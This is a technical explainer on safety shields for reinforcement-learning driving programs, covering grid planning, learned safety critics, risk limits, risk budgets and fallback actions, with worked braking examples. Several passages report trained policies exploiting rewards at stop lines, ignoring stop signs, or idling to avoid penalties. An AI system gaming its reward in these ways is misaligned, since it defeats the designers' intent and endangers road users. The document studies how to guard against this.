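# Safety shields for autonomous driving: exact planning on a grid, learned approximation, and the errors of each

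## What a driving shield does and the two ways to obtain one

A safety shield for an automated car checks each manoeuvre the driving program chooses before the car carries it out. If the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, the shield allows the manoeuvre; if not, it substitutes a safer one. Engineers mostly use shields with driving programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives numerical rewards for the results. Such programs can drive efficiently, but the training method doesn't guarantee that they won't crash. Engineers can obtain a shield by exact planning, which works out in advance which manoeuvres are safe in every cell of a grid of road situations, or by learning, which fits a function to driving data and uses it to judge which manoeuvres are safe.

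### States, actions and policies

A *state* gives the positions and speeds of the car and nearby road users at one moment. An *action* is what the car does for the next short interval, such as braking hard or holding its speed. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and after reinforcement learning it is usually a neural network. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model that lists the states and actions and gives the probability of each possible next state for every state-action pair. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

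*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) models a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights as an MDP. The car chooses among four accelerations (−4, −2, 0 and +2 m/s²), while another driver and a pedestrian move partly at random. The *forbidden states* are those the safety rule excludes, which in this model are collisions. A run that reaches a forbidden state is an *unsafe trajectory*.

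### Why rewards give no guarantee

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over a run, averaged over possible outcomes. Safety usually enters that sum as a finite penalty for crashing, which other rewards can outweigh. Bouton and colleagues gave their car 1 point for completing the turn, and tried penalties of 1 to 5 points for a collision and up to 0.05 points for each action. With a collision penalty of 1 and an action penalty of 0.05, arriving one step sooner gains 0.05 points, while crashing instead of succeeding loses 2 (the missed point plus the penalty). Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a policy that arrives one step sooner therefore scores higher even if its chance of crashing is 2 percentage points higher.

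Raising the penalty can also fail. When the penalty was 5 points, the car in that experiment learned to stay where it was. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that the right weight depends on how well the policy already drives. A beginner facing a heavy penalty does best by not driving, so the weight would have to grow as the driving improves. The paper also estimated the crash rate at which driving and not moving score equally under reward functions from published research. Even under the most cautious of these, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States would score at least as well as one that never moves.

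Even a well-chosen penalty shapes a policy only through the situations that come up in training, and a neural network extrapolates everywhere else. In 10,000 simulated runs of each scenario, the reward-trained policies of Bouton and colleagues collided 0.2% to 0.96% of the time. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) raised the penalty for a safety violation from 0 to 1,000 in several control problems, including one in which a car follows another. Higher penalties made the controllers safer but did not make them safe.

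These are small networks on toy roads, but larger efforts have not removed the problem. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reported that the best reinforcement-learning drivers of its time fell far short of the human record, which it gives as one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km on the harder streets of San Francisco. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies for the Estonian city of Tartu by letting copies of the same driver share the road. In test scenarios, the policies got through intersections without collisions, but they also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The reliance on cooperation is the most worrying of these faults here, because it may cause no crash until the car meets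 somebody who does not give way.

### A car and a stationary obstacle

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. For hard braking at 4 m/s², this is v²/8, or 12.5 m from 10 m/s (36 km/h) and 50 m from 20 m/s (72 km/h).

A car drives towards a broken-down lorry and chooses one of the four accelerations above once per second. The state consists of the gap to the lorry and the car's speed. At 10 m/s with a gap of 12 m, the car is already half a metre short of its stopping distance, though a collision detector would have nothing to report yet. If the car brakes as hard as it can, it hits the lorry two seconds later at 2 m/s, and every other choice is worse.

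An action can be unsafe earlier than that. At a gap of 20 m the car could stop with 7.5 m to spare. If it holds its speed for one more second, though, it has 10 m left and needs 12.5. The unsafe act was holding the speed, and it took place 20 m from the lorry, in a state from which the car could still have stopped. The same arithmetic gives each action its own limit at 10 m/s:

| Action for the next second | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance from there | Smallest safe gap now |
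|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 8 m | 6 m/s | 4.5 m | 12.5 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 9 m | 8 m/s | 8 m | 17 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m | 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 22.5 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 11 m | 12 m/s | 18 m | 29 m |

So a shield has to look ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car heading for a cliff. The car must slow down well before anything abnormal happens, and avoid every state from which going over the edge is unavoidable.

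When the road is dry and the lorry stays put, each action is either safe or unsafe. When chance is involved, safety is a matter of degree, measured by the action's *failure probability*. This is the chance of reaching a forbidden state if the car takes that action now and the safest available action at every later step. Suppose that on one approach in a hundred the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 2 m/s². It then needs v²/4 metres to stop, which is 25 m at 10 m/s. With a gap of 30 m, braking at once stops the car in time on either surface, so its failure probability is 0. Holding speed for a second leaves 20 m, which is enough on the dry road but too little on the slippery one, so its failure probability is 0.01. The shield blocks any action whose failure probability is above the *risk limit*, so it allows holding speed only if the limit is at least 0.01.

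Failure probability assumes ideal driving from the next step onwards, whereas the *unsafe-trajectory rate* is the share of runs that end in a forbidden state under a stated policy, traffic model and run length. The two can differ by as much as 1. On the dry road, at 30 m and 10 m/s, holding speed has a failure probability of 0, but a policy that always holds its speed hits the lorry on every run, which gives it an unsafe-trajectory rate of 1.

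### The shield at work

Now suppose the same policy has a shield that replaces a blocked action with the mildest permitted one. The policy still proposes to hold speed at every step, so the shield alone prevents the crash. At 30 m the shield permits the proposal, since the gap exceeds 22.5 m. At 20 m it blocks the proposal and brakes at 2 m/s² instead. A second later the gap is 11 m and the speed is 8 m/s, and the shield permits only hard braking. After another second, the gap is 5 m and the speed is 4 m/s. Two more seconds of braking at 2 m/s² stop the car 1 m from the lorry.

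Bouton and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. A policy that chose at random among the actions their shield permitted had no collisions in 10,000 runs with a pedestrian, another car, or both, but it was slow, taking 76 to 87 time steps per turn. A policy trained under the same shield also had no collisions and took 17 to 28. However, the shield guaranteed only that the probability of a safe run would exceed 0.9999, and they acknowledge that more simulations might reveal collisions. The simulated traffic also behaved as the shield's model assumed. If the shield permits no action, the car needs a *fallback action*, which was hard braking in the runs with both a car and a pedestrian.

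The idea came from chip design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small extra circuit to hardware too complex to prove correct. The circuit reads the design's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when it would break one of a few critical rules. The paper's example is a traffic-light controller where a highway meets a farm road. The controller's timing logic can be arbitrarily complex, but the two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and there must be a red phase before green passes from one road to the other. Computing the shield stays feasible because the computation uses these rules and not the controller's inner workings.

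Alshiekh and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI paper. Besides the rules, the shield needs a model of how the world responds to an action, and they name this requirement as the main downside of the approach. In one of their tests, a simulated car learned to circle a block without touching the walls. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. There was no other traffic, so the test was more of the principle than of driving. *Follow the STARs* (2025) still describes a shield as a check that treats the policy as a black box, and contrasts this with methods that build the rules into the policy and must start again when the rules change.

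### During training or afterwards

An engineer can switch the shield on while the policy is still learning or add it to a finished policy. Brorholt and colleagues call the first a pre-shield and the second a post-shield. Alshiekh and colleagues use similar terms for a different distinction, whether the shield acts before or after the policy chooses an action. Their "preemptive" shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and their "post-posed" shield corrects the policy's choice if necessary. Either can be active during training, but only the post-posed shield fits a policy that is already fixed, because it requires no change to the policy.

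The timing makes a large difference to how well the car drives. In the car-following problem, where the aim is to stay as close as possible to the vehicle ahead without hitting it, Brorholt and colleagues measured an average cost of 6,912 for the policy trained under the shield and 11,371 for the policy that received its shield afterwards. They tried to lower the second policy's cost by choosing more carefully among the permitted replacement actions, but the best method cut it by only 5.3%. They explain that a policy trained without a shield may have built its whole plan on manoeuvres that the shield blocks, while a policy trained under the shield has learned to plan without them.

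A policy trained under a shield still needs the shield after training. With a correcting shield, the designer has to decide what reward the policy gets for a blocked proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the proposal, but observe that the final policy may still contain unsafe choices. They also consider giving it the reward of the replacement action. The policy then has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Without the shield, the car would carry out the unsafe proposals.

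### Planning on a grid or learning a function

Everything so far assumes that the shield can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. School physics is enough to do this for the lorry, but an intersection with other people in it requires computing or estimating which actions are safe.

A *grid shield* is built by dividing the continuous states into finitely many cells and assessing every action in every cell. Bouton and colleagues used cells of 2 m by 2 m/s for vehicles and computed the probabilities by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each cell from its possible successors until the values stop changing. Brorholt and colleagues use no probabilities. They treat the surroundings as an opponent in a game and permit an action only if no reply by the opponent can force the car out of the safe cells. Their later tool, *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), automates this and compresses the resulting large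 table into a decision tree. Table size is a persistent problem with grid shields. The grid of Bouton and colleagues had 204 states for their own car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, which gives more than 23 million combinations. They avoided a table of that size by solving for the other car and the pedestrian separately and permitting only actions that both solutions allowed.

A *learned shield* replaces the table with a fitted function. Bouton and colleagues point out that their safety probability is analogous to the Q function of reinforcement learning, the expected return from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. Neural networks already learn Q functions from experience, so a network, called a safety critic, can learn to predict collisions in much the same way. It takes positions and speeds as inputs without dividing them into cells, and another pedestrian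 adds only a few inputs, where a grid would need many times more entries. Unlike a grid calculation, which is exact for the model on the grid, a fitted function has no guarantee of being exact.

Grid and learned shields each have their own source of error, and they share a third. A grid shield has *discretisation error* because it gives one verdict for a whole cell. Suppose a cell covers gaps of 10 to 12 m and speeds of 8 to 10 m/s. The car can stop within 12 m from 8 m/s, but not within 10 m from 10 m/s. A verdict based on the worst corner blocks hard braking throughout the cell, even where it would work (a *wrongly blocked action*). A verdict based on the centre, where 11 m is enough to stop from 9 m/s, allows hard braking even in the corner where it fails (a *wrongly allowed action*). A learned shield has *approximation error*, the difference between the network's output and the true failure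 probability. This error can go in either direction and depends on the training data and the fitting procedure, and there are no cell boundaries to show where to look for it. Both kinds of shield also have *model error* if the traffic or the vehicle differs from what their makers assumed. If the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4, the car needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 12.5 m, and neither a finer grid nor a better-fitted network will correct the mistake.

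## Choosing the safety rule, the risk limit and the fallback action

Before computing a grid shield or training a learned one, an engineer must decide which events to forbid, how to predict other road users, how much risk to accept, and what the car should do when no acceptable action is left. A finer grid or a better network only makes the calculated consequences of these choices more accurate.

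### What to forbid

The obvious rule is that the car must never collide. Bouton and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "globally", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One of their examples is "globally, no collision" with a threshold of 0.99, which means the probability of never colliding must exceed 0.99. This is equivalent to a risk limit of 0.01.

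A car that waits at the junction forever satisfies this rule, but it breaks the rule "no collision until the car reaches its goal". In this logic, an "until" statement is true only if the second event, here reaching the goal, eventually happens.

The same action can have different failure probabilities under the two rules. Suppose a left turn carries a collision risk of at least 0.005 however long the car waits for a gap, and the risk limit is 0.001. Under "never collide", waiting has a failure probability of 0 because the safest continuation is to keep waiting, so the shield always permits waiting and blocks the turn. Under the "until" rule, every action, including waiting, has a failure probability of at least 0.005. The shield therefore permits no action, which at least shows the engineer that the limit and the task are incompatible.

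However, the "until" rule does not force the car to turn. If the turn's risk is only 0.0005, the shield permits the turn, but it also permits waiting another second, because the car can still turn afterwards. The same is true a second later, so a policy can postpone the turn indefinitely without proposing a blocked action.

A deadline would fix this problem. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) covers only rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "Never collide" and "cross within 60 seconds" qualify, but "cross eventually" does not. However, a shield with a deadline would count a late crossing and a collision as the same failure, so near the end of the 60 seconds it could choose a risky gap in traffic over a certain delay. It seems safer to give the shield only the collision rule and use the policy's rewards to encourage progress, as Bouton and colleagues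 do in their intersection study.

Some traffic rules depend on what the car has already done. At a stop sign, for example, you can't tell from the car's position and speed whether it has already stopped. Goodall and Belardinelli handle such rules by adding to each state a small record of the car's progress in following the rule. For a stop sign, the record is a single yes or no for whether the car has stopped.

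The rule also needs a time span. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, note that over an unlimited future the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the action, so a shield cannot distinguish safer actions from riskier ones. They therefore look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Too short a span misses collisions that are already unavoidable, like the one with the lorry 12 m ahead. They tested a ten-step span in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts. On a small map with one ghost, their shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. On a larger map with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, which they attribute to ten steps being too few to keep the player from being surrounded.

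### Worst case or probabilities

A shield also needs an assumption about how other road users will move. It can treat them as opponents who may make any move within their physical limits, as the game-based shield of Brorholt and colleagues does. Or it can assign probabilities to their moves, as Bouton and colleagues do by assuming that a pedestrian is equally likely to walk at 0, 1 or 2 m/s.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m from the car's path and could set off towards it at 2 m/s at any moment. In the worst case, the pedestrian sets off now and reaches the path in one second. A car 5 m long, travelling at 10 m/s, needs 12.5 m to stop. For the whole car to pass within that second, its front must be at most 5 m from the line where the pedestrian would cross. Between 5 m and 12.5 m from the line, the car can neither stop before it nor clear it in time, and there is a similar range of distances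 at every other speed. A worst-case shield therefore stops the car before the line and keeps it there for as long as the pedestrian stands at the kerb.

Now suppose that only one such pedestrian in 2,000 steps out while the car is in that stretch. Driving on has a failure probability of 0.0005, so a risk limit of 0.001 lets the car pass. The car makes better progress, but its safety depends on the one-in-2,000 figure being accurate. Outside a school the true figure might be one in 50, and the shield would keep using 0.0005 until somebody changed the model.

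Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint can leave the car with no action that satisfies it when uncertainty is high, and that a probabilistic guarantee holds on real roads only if the traffic model is conservative. Their own model is not fully conservative, because it assumes that the other driver always yields to crossing pedestrians and gives way when turning left. The guarantee does not cover drivers who don't. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a compromise by treating the probabilities themselves as uncertain and guarding against the worst case among them.

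### Absolute and relative limits

A shield with a fixed risk limit, as described so far, follows an *absolute* rule. Jansen and colleagues mention a 0.5% collision limit for an autonomous taxi as a sensible specification, but they prefer not to block actions by a fixed limit, because in some states every action is dangerous and the limit would block them all.

Their *relative* rule compares each action with the safest one available. It uses a number δ between 0 and 1, and permits an action if

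δ × (failure probability of the action) ≤ (failure probability of the safest action).

With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the car always has something to do. Here is how the two rules treat the same proposals, with an absolute limit of 0.01 and δ = 0.5:

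| Situation | Risk of safest action | Risk of proposed action | Absolute rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0 | 0.0001 | Permits | Blocks |
| Busy junction | 0.004 | 0.007 | Permits | Permits |
| Emergency | 0.20 | 0.35 | Blocks every action | Permits |

The relative rule is strictest on the open road, where the proposed risk is tiny, and most lenient in the emergency, where it accepts 15 extra percentage points of risk. This seems backwards for a car. Jansen and colleagues also suggest temporarily lowering δ when the learner stops making progress. This does no harm in Pac-Man, but a car often stops making progress because it is waiting at a crowded crossing, where a laxer shield would be dangerous.

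### How small risks add up

Both rules evaluate each action separately, using a failure probability that assumes ideal driving afterwards. But a real policy can take one permitted risk after another. Jansen and colleagues concede that a sequence of bad choices may still break the safety rule with high probability.

Suppose a car passes 100 driveways and takes an independent 1% risk of a collision at each one. An absolute limit of 0.01 on the risk of each action permits all 100 passes. The probability of completing them without a collision is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the car crashes on about 63% of its runs.

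The risks add up like this only if each is a new one. In the earlier example of the lorry and the occasional slippery road, holding speed at 30 m had a failure probability of 0.01. Braking at 20 m then also has a failure probability of 0.01, but both figures refer to the same slippery patch, so the whole approach still fails one time in a hundred.

This qualifies the guarantee in the intersection study. Bouton and colleagues state that the trained policy meets the chosen probability, but their shield also judges one action at a time. With their limit of 0.0001 per action, the risk over a 28-step turn could in principle reach 0.28%. Their 10,000 runs without a collision suggest that the actual risk was well below that.

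The simplest remedy is to divide the limit for the run among its steps, so that the step limits add up to no more than the total. Goodall and Belardinelli do this, and when the shield rejects a proposed action, a *backup policy* trained only to avoid violations acts instead. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that the whole run then stays within its limit, provided the backup policy is safe enough at the start and the shield classifies every action correctly. If a total limit of 0.01 is divided equally, each step gets 0.0001 in a 100-step run and about 0.000006 in a half-hour drive with one decision per second.

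However, dividing the limit wastes the allowance from uneventful steps. A shield with a limit of 0.0001 per step prevents the car from holding its speed at 30 m from the lorry, even if this is the only risk on the drive and is within the limit for the whole run.

### What a shield can guarantee over a whole run

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, asked whether a shield can keep every policy within the limit for the run without ever interfering with a policy that already respects the limit. If the limit is 0, a shield can do both. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they proved that there is a five-state model in which no shield can do both.

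Their proof translates easily to a road. Suppose a car is equally likely to arrive at junction A or junction B. At either one, it can wait safely or pull out in front of a lorry and crash for certain. The risk limit is 0.5, which is far too high for a real road but keeps the arithmetic simple. A policy that pulls out only at A, or only at B, crashes on half its runs and is within the limit, but a policy that pulls out at both crashes every time.

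Suppose the car is at A and the policy proposes to pull out. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with the policy that pulls out only at A, which was within the risk limit. If it permits the move, and for the same reason permits pulling out at B, the policy that pulls out at both junctions crashes on every run. The car visits only one junction per run, so the run's history does not show what the policy would have done at the other.

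A designer therefore has to give something up, and Heck and colleagues describe three ways to do it. An *optimistic* shield assumes the policy would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that did not arise. It never interferes with a policy that is within the risk limit, but it can let the total risk exceed that limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible in those situations, which keeps the risk within the limit but causes many needless interventions. A *saturated* shield fixes in advance where the car may take risks, for example at A but not at B. It keeps the risk within the limit, and could not permit any further policy without exceeding it.

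One of their examples compares the optimistic and pessimistic shields. An agent passes through three stages. It can take or avoid a 10% risk at each of the first two and faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the third, so its total risk is between 10% and 27.1%. The limit is 20%. At the first stage, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the risk. The optimistic shield starts from the best total, 10%, which leaves 10 percentage points to spare. The coin toss uses 4.5 of them, so the shield permits it. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst total, 27.1%, and permits risks only once the agent's caution has lowered the total by 7.1 points. The coin toss lowers it by about 4, so the shield blocks it.

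No general algorithm produces a saturated shield, but Heck and colleagues build approximations to one. They begin with a shield that permits only the safest actions and add choices from recorded runs one at a time, keeping each addition only if the worst policy the shield would permit is still within the limit. They tested these shields on small grid worlds and a power-management task, not on road traffic. They compared them with a variant of the relative rule that permits a fixed margin of extra risk instead of a multiple. In the power-management task, with a limit of 1%, this variant blocked nothing, and a reward-seeking agent failed with a probability of 47.9%. With the shield built from recorded runs, the same agent's failure probability was 1.0%, and the shield permitted 79% of its actions.

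The relative variant did not always fail. For a reward-seeking drone on the larger of two maps, with a risk limit of 20%, it permitted 91.5% of the actions and kept the risk at 13.9%, while the shield from recorded runs permitted 74.3%. But we cannot tell from the rule beforehand whether the variant will fail. For a car, that is a strong reason to prefer a shield with a proven risk limit, even if it interferes more.

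### A risk budget that travels with the car

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the remaining risk part of the state. The car starts with a budget equal to the limit for the whole run. With each action, the policy also declares what budget it will have in each situation that could come next. The shield accepts the declaration on two conditions:

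- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the situations, is no larger than the current budget. A collision counts as a budget of 1.
- No situation gets a budget smaller than its own minimum failure probability, since the car could not keep to it.

Suppose a car with a budget of 0.02 has to pass a parked van and then turn at a junction. If it holds its speed past the van, it collides with probability 0.01, finds the junction empty with probability 0.79, and finds it busy with probability 0.20. The collision uses up 0.01 of the budget, which leaves 0.01 to divide between the two junction cases. The car can turn at an empty junction without risk, so the policy assigns that case a budget of 0. The busy junction can then have a budget of 0.05, because 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01.

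At the second step the car finds the junction busy, and turning at once carries a collision risk of 0.04. The shield permits the turn because 0.04 is below the budget of 0.05. The total risk, measured from the start, is 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.018, which is within the limit of 0.02. An absolute limit of 0.02 at each step would have blocked the turn. If the car had instead slowed down for the van and taken no risk there, the budget at the busy junction could have been 0.10.

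Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained on these extended states stays within the limit over the whole run, both during and after training. This solves the problem of junctions A and B, because the policy has to divide its budget between them before chance decides which one the car reaches. But the policy must learn to handle budgets, so an engineer cannot simply add this shield to a finished driving program.

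The method also requires known probabilities for everything that affects safety. In tests on grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, the agent stayed within its limits and earned more reward than two standard methods of constrained learning. However, it sometimes learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent. None of the tests involved driving. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget and doesn't need a known model, but it limits an expected discounted cost.

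A risk budget for a whole run allows a car that has driven cautiously for most of its journey to take a large risk at the last crossing. Road users might dislike this, because the pedestrian there faces that risk even though the run stays within its limit. A designer could add an absolute limit for single actions on top of the budget, but this would remove some of the flexibility that makes budgets attractive.

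### When the shield permits nothing

Under an absolute limit, a car can end up with no permitted action even if the shield has worked correctly. An action with a failure probability of 0.01 may lead, one time in fifty, to a situation where even the best response fails half the time. Because the limit permits such an action, the car needs a fallback for when that situation occurs.

Whenever the shield permits no action, Bouton and colleagues fall back on the action most likely to satisfy the safety rule. The relative rule needs no separate fallback, because it never blocks the safest action. Goodall and Belardinelli use their backup policy whenever the shield rejects an action, even if other actions are permitted. This is simpler but overrides the driving policy more than necessary.

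Choosing the action with the lowest failure probability cannot distinguish between actions when a collision is certain. Suppose the car is 20 m from the lorry at 10 m/s and the road turns out to be slippery, so that it can brake at only 2 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so every action has a failure probability of 1, and the relative rule would permit them all, even with δ = 1. Yet braking as hard as possible reduces the impact speed to about 4.5 m/s, compared with 10 m/s if the car holds its speed. A fallback therefore needs a second criterion, such as impact speed, when the probabilities are equal.

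Braking hard can itself cause a collision, although many designers would choose it as the fallback. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and another vehicle follows 8 m behind at the same speed, with a driver who takes a second to react. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² and the follower then brakes equally hard, the follower hits it at 4 m/s, just as the car comes to rest. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the follower can avoid it by braking at 4 m/s². The car then needs 25 m to stop instead of 12.5 m, so gentle braking is the better fallback with 30 m of clear road ahead, but it cannot stop the car in time with only 15 m.

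A shield can make this distinction only if its model includes the following vehicle. In the intersection study, no vehicle follows the car, so hard braking carries no risk of a rear-end collision. Braking can still be wrong in the middle of the junction, where a stationary car blocks crossing traffic and accelerating out of the way may be safer. The fallback of Bouton and colleagues compares all four actions, so it can choose to accelerate in such a case, which a fixed braking rule would not allow. But if a sensor fails or the car meets something the model does not contain, there are no probabilities to compare, so the designer still has to supply a fixed manoeuvre.

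## Computing a shield by exact planning on a grid

Once the engineer has chosen the safety rule, the traffic model and the risk limit, a computer can work out which actions to permit in each cell of the grid. If the model treats other road users as opponents, the computer deletes unsafe cells until only safe ones remain. If the model has probabilities, the computer uses value iteration.

### Deleting unsafe cells

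The worst-case algorithm begins by assuming that a cell is safe unless it contains a forbidden state, and then corrects this assumption round by round:

1. For each cell and each action, list every cell the car could be in one time step later, whatever the other road users do.
2. Delete every cell that contains a forbidden state.
3. Check each remaining cell. If every action there could lead to a deleted cell, delete it too.
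4. Repeat step 3 until a whole round deletes nothing.
5. In each cell that remains, permit the actions that cannot lead to a deleted cell.

The procedure has to end, because the grid has finitely many cells and every round except the last removes at least one. *Uppaal Coshy* states the result as an equation. If F is the set of cells without forbidden states, the safe set S satisfies

S = {cells in F from which some action leads only to cells in S}.

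S appears on both sides of the equation, so more than one set can satisfy it. The empty set is one solution, because if no cell is safe then no action leads to a safe cell, but a shield built on it would block every action. The tool therefore computes the largest solution. Deletion finds this solution because it starts with every cell in F and removes a cell only when it must. The resulting shield blocks only the actions that the grid and the model require it to block.

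The example of the car and the stationary lorry can be worked by hand if the car travels at 0, 4 or 8 m/s, the gap is a multiple of 2 m, and each step lasts one second. The car can brake at 4 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 4 m/s² up to its top speed of 8 m/s. Braking for one second from 8 m/s covers 6 m and slows the car to 4 m/s, and braking for another second covers 2 m and stops it. States with a gap below zero are forbidden because the car has driven into the lorry.

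In the first round, braking from 8 m/s takes the car farther than the gap if the gap is 0, 2 or 4 m, and so does braking from 4 m/s if the gap is 0. The other actions are worse, so the first round deletes these four cells. It keeps the cell with 8 m/s and a gap of 6 m, because braking there leads to the cell with 4 m/s and a gap of 0, which was still on the grid when the round began. That second cell is now gone, so the second round deletes the cell with 8 m/s and a gap of 6 m as well. The third round deletes nothing.

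| Speed | Gaps deleted in round 1 | Gaps deleted in round 2 | Smallest gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | none | none | 0 m |
| 4 m/s | 0 m | none | 2 m |
| 8 m/s | 0, 2 and 4 m | 6 m | 8 m |

The last column determines which actions are permitted. Holding 8 m/s covers 8 m and must leave at least 8 m, so it needs a gap of 16 m. Holding 4 m/s covers 4 m and must leave at least 2 m, so it needs 6 m. Accelerating from 4 to 8 m/s covers 6 m and must leave at least 8 m, so it needs 14 m. Setting off from a standstill needs 4 m.

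The smallest gaps match the stopping distances from the formula v²/8, which gives 2 m at 4 m/s and 8 m at 8 m/s. The grid is exact here because every move covers a multiple of 2 m and ends at one of the three speeds, so the car always lands on a grid point. If the car could also brake at 2 m/s², then in one step from 8 m/s it would travel 7 m and slow to 6 m/s, and the grid has no entry for the new gap or the new speed. The engineer would have to round or let each cell stand for a range of states, and either would introduce discretisation error.

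Changing the coordinates can make a grid work better. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) points out that a grid often fits badly with the way a system moves, which makes the shield too cautious. In extreme cases, no grid works on the original coordinates, but a simple one works on transformed coordinates. For the lorry, a suitable coordinate is the gap minus the stopping distance v²/8. Full braking leaves this number unchanged, and the car is safe as long as the number is not negative, so a single boundary at zero can replace the whole table. Such a simple formula rarely exists for traffic with several road users.

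### From the lorry to real dynamics

Step 1 was easy for the lorry, but it can be the hardest part for a realistic vehicle model. No algorithm can decide in general which cells a complicated system can reach. *Uppaal Coshy* takes evenly spaced points in each cell, simulates each action from each point, and records where the simulations end. It can repeat the simulations if the outcome is partly random. This method works for almost any model, but it can miss a cell the car could reach, and the shield may then permit an action it should have blocked.

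The user of the tool also has to decide how to treat states outside the grid. If a vehicle ahead pulls away until the gap is larger than any on the grid, it makes sense to count that as safe, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a speed above the grid's maximum. The tool can treat leaving the grid as safe or unsafe, but by default it stops with an error.

Alshiekh and colleagues define their game so that the shield wins automatically once the surroundings do something the model rules out. Without this convention, the algorithm would delete cells because of events that the engineer has declared impossible. It also means that the guarantee lapses if such an event happens on a real road.

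The deletion itself takes little computation. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) reports that the computation needed to build and solve the game is proportional to the number of states. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, used the method in the driving simulator Carla for two cars approaching a junction. Each car had 51 possible distances from the junction and 21 possible speeds, which gives about 1.15 million combinations for the two cars, and computing the shield took 1.5 seconds. The model deliberately overestimated how fast the cars accelerate and underestimated how well they brake. The shield prevented a collision in every scenario tested, but the simulated vehicles occasionally entered states for which it had no action, which Cano Córdoba attributes to discretisation error.

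### Value iteration

Now suppose the road near the lorry is icy in places. Each time the car brakes, it has a one-in-ten chance of sliding and keeping its speed for that second. Because the car might slide every time, the deletion algorithm keeps deleting cells until it has removed every one in which the car is moving, and the resulting shield never lets the car set off.

Value iteration calculates failure probabilities instead. It starts by giving forbidden states a value of 1 and all other states a value of 0, whatever the action. Each round then computes a new estimate for every state *s* and action *a* from the previous one:

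Pₖ₊₁(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × min Pₖ(s′, a′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in each. The new estimate is the average failure probability of the next states, assuming the car takes the safest action in each. Forbidden states keep the value 1.

For a car braking from 8 m/s at a gap of 10 m, the estimate is still 0 after the first round, because the car cannot hit the lorry within one second. After the second round it is 0.1, because a car that slides in the first second is then 2 m from the lorry at 8 m/s and crashes in the next second. The third round adds the case in which the brakes work in the first second (probability 0.9) and the car slides in the second (probability 0.1). The car is then touching the lorry at 4 m/s and is certain to crash in the third second. This raises the estimate to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and later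 rounds do not change it.

The same calculation at a gap of 16 m gives 0.0199. With a risk limit of 0.02, the shield therefore permits braking from 8 m/s at gaps of 16 m or more, and holding 8 m/s at gaps of 24 m or more. On the dry road, the minimum gaps were 8 m and 16 m. If the car is closer than 16 m at 8 m/s, no action is within the limit, so the car needs its fallback. With a risk limit of 0, value iteration would permit the same actions as deletion, because a failure probability of 0 means no possible sequence of events ends in a crash.

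After *k* rounds, the estimate is the probability of failing within *k* steps, so the ten-step look-ahead that Jansen and colleagues used in Pac-Man corresponds to ten rounds. For an unlimited future, the program runs until the estimates almost stop changing. Because they start at 0 and rise toward the true value, stopping early makes actions look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by building their shield on an upper bound of the failure probability, so any remaining error overstates the risk.

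Bouton and colleagues instead compute the probability of success, starting with 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere, and take the maximum over actions rather than the minimum. Their estimates also rise towards the true value, but stopping early now underestimates the probability of success, which makes the shield too cautious rather than too lax.

### The left-turn experiment

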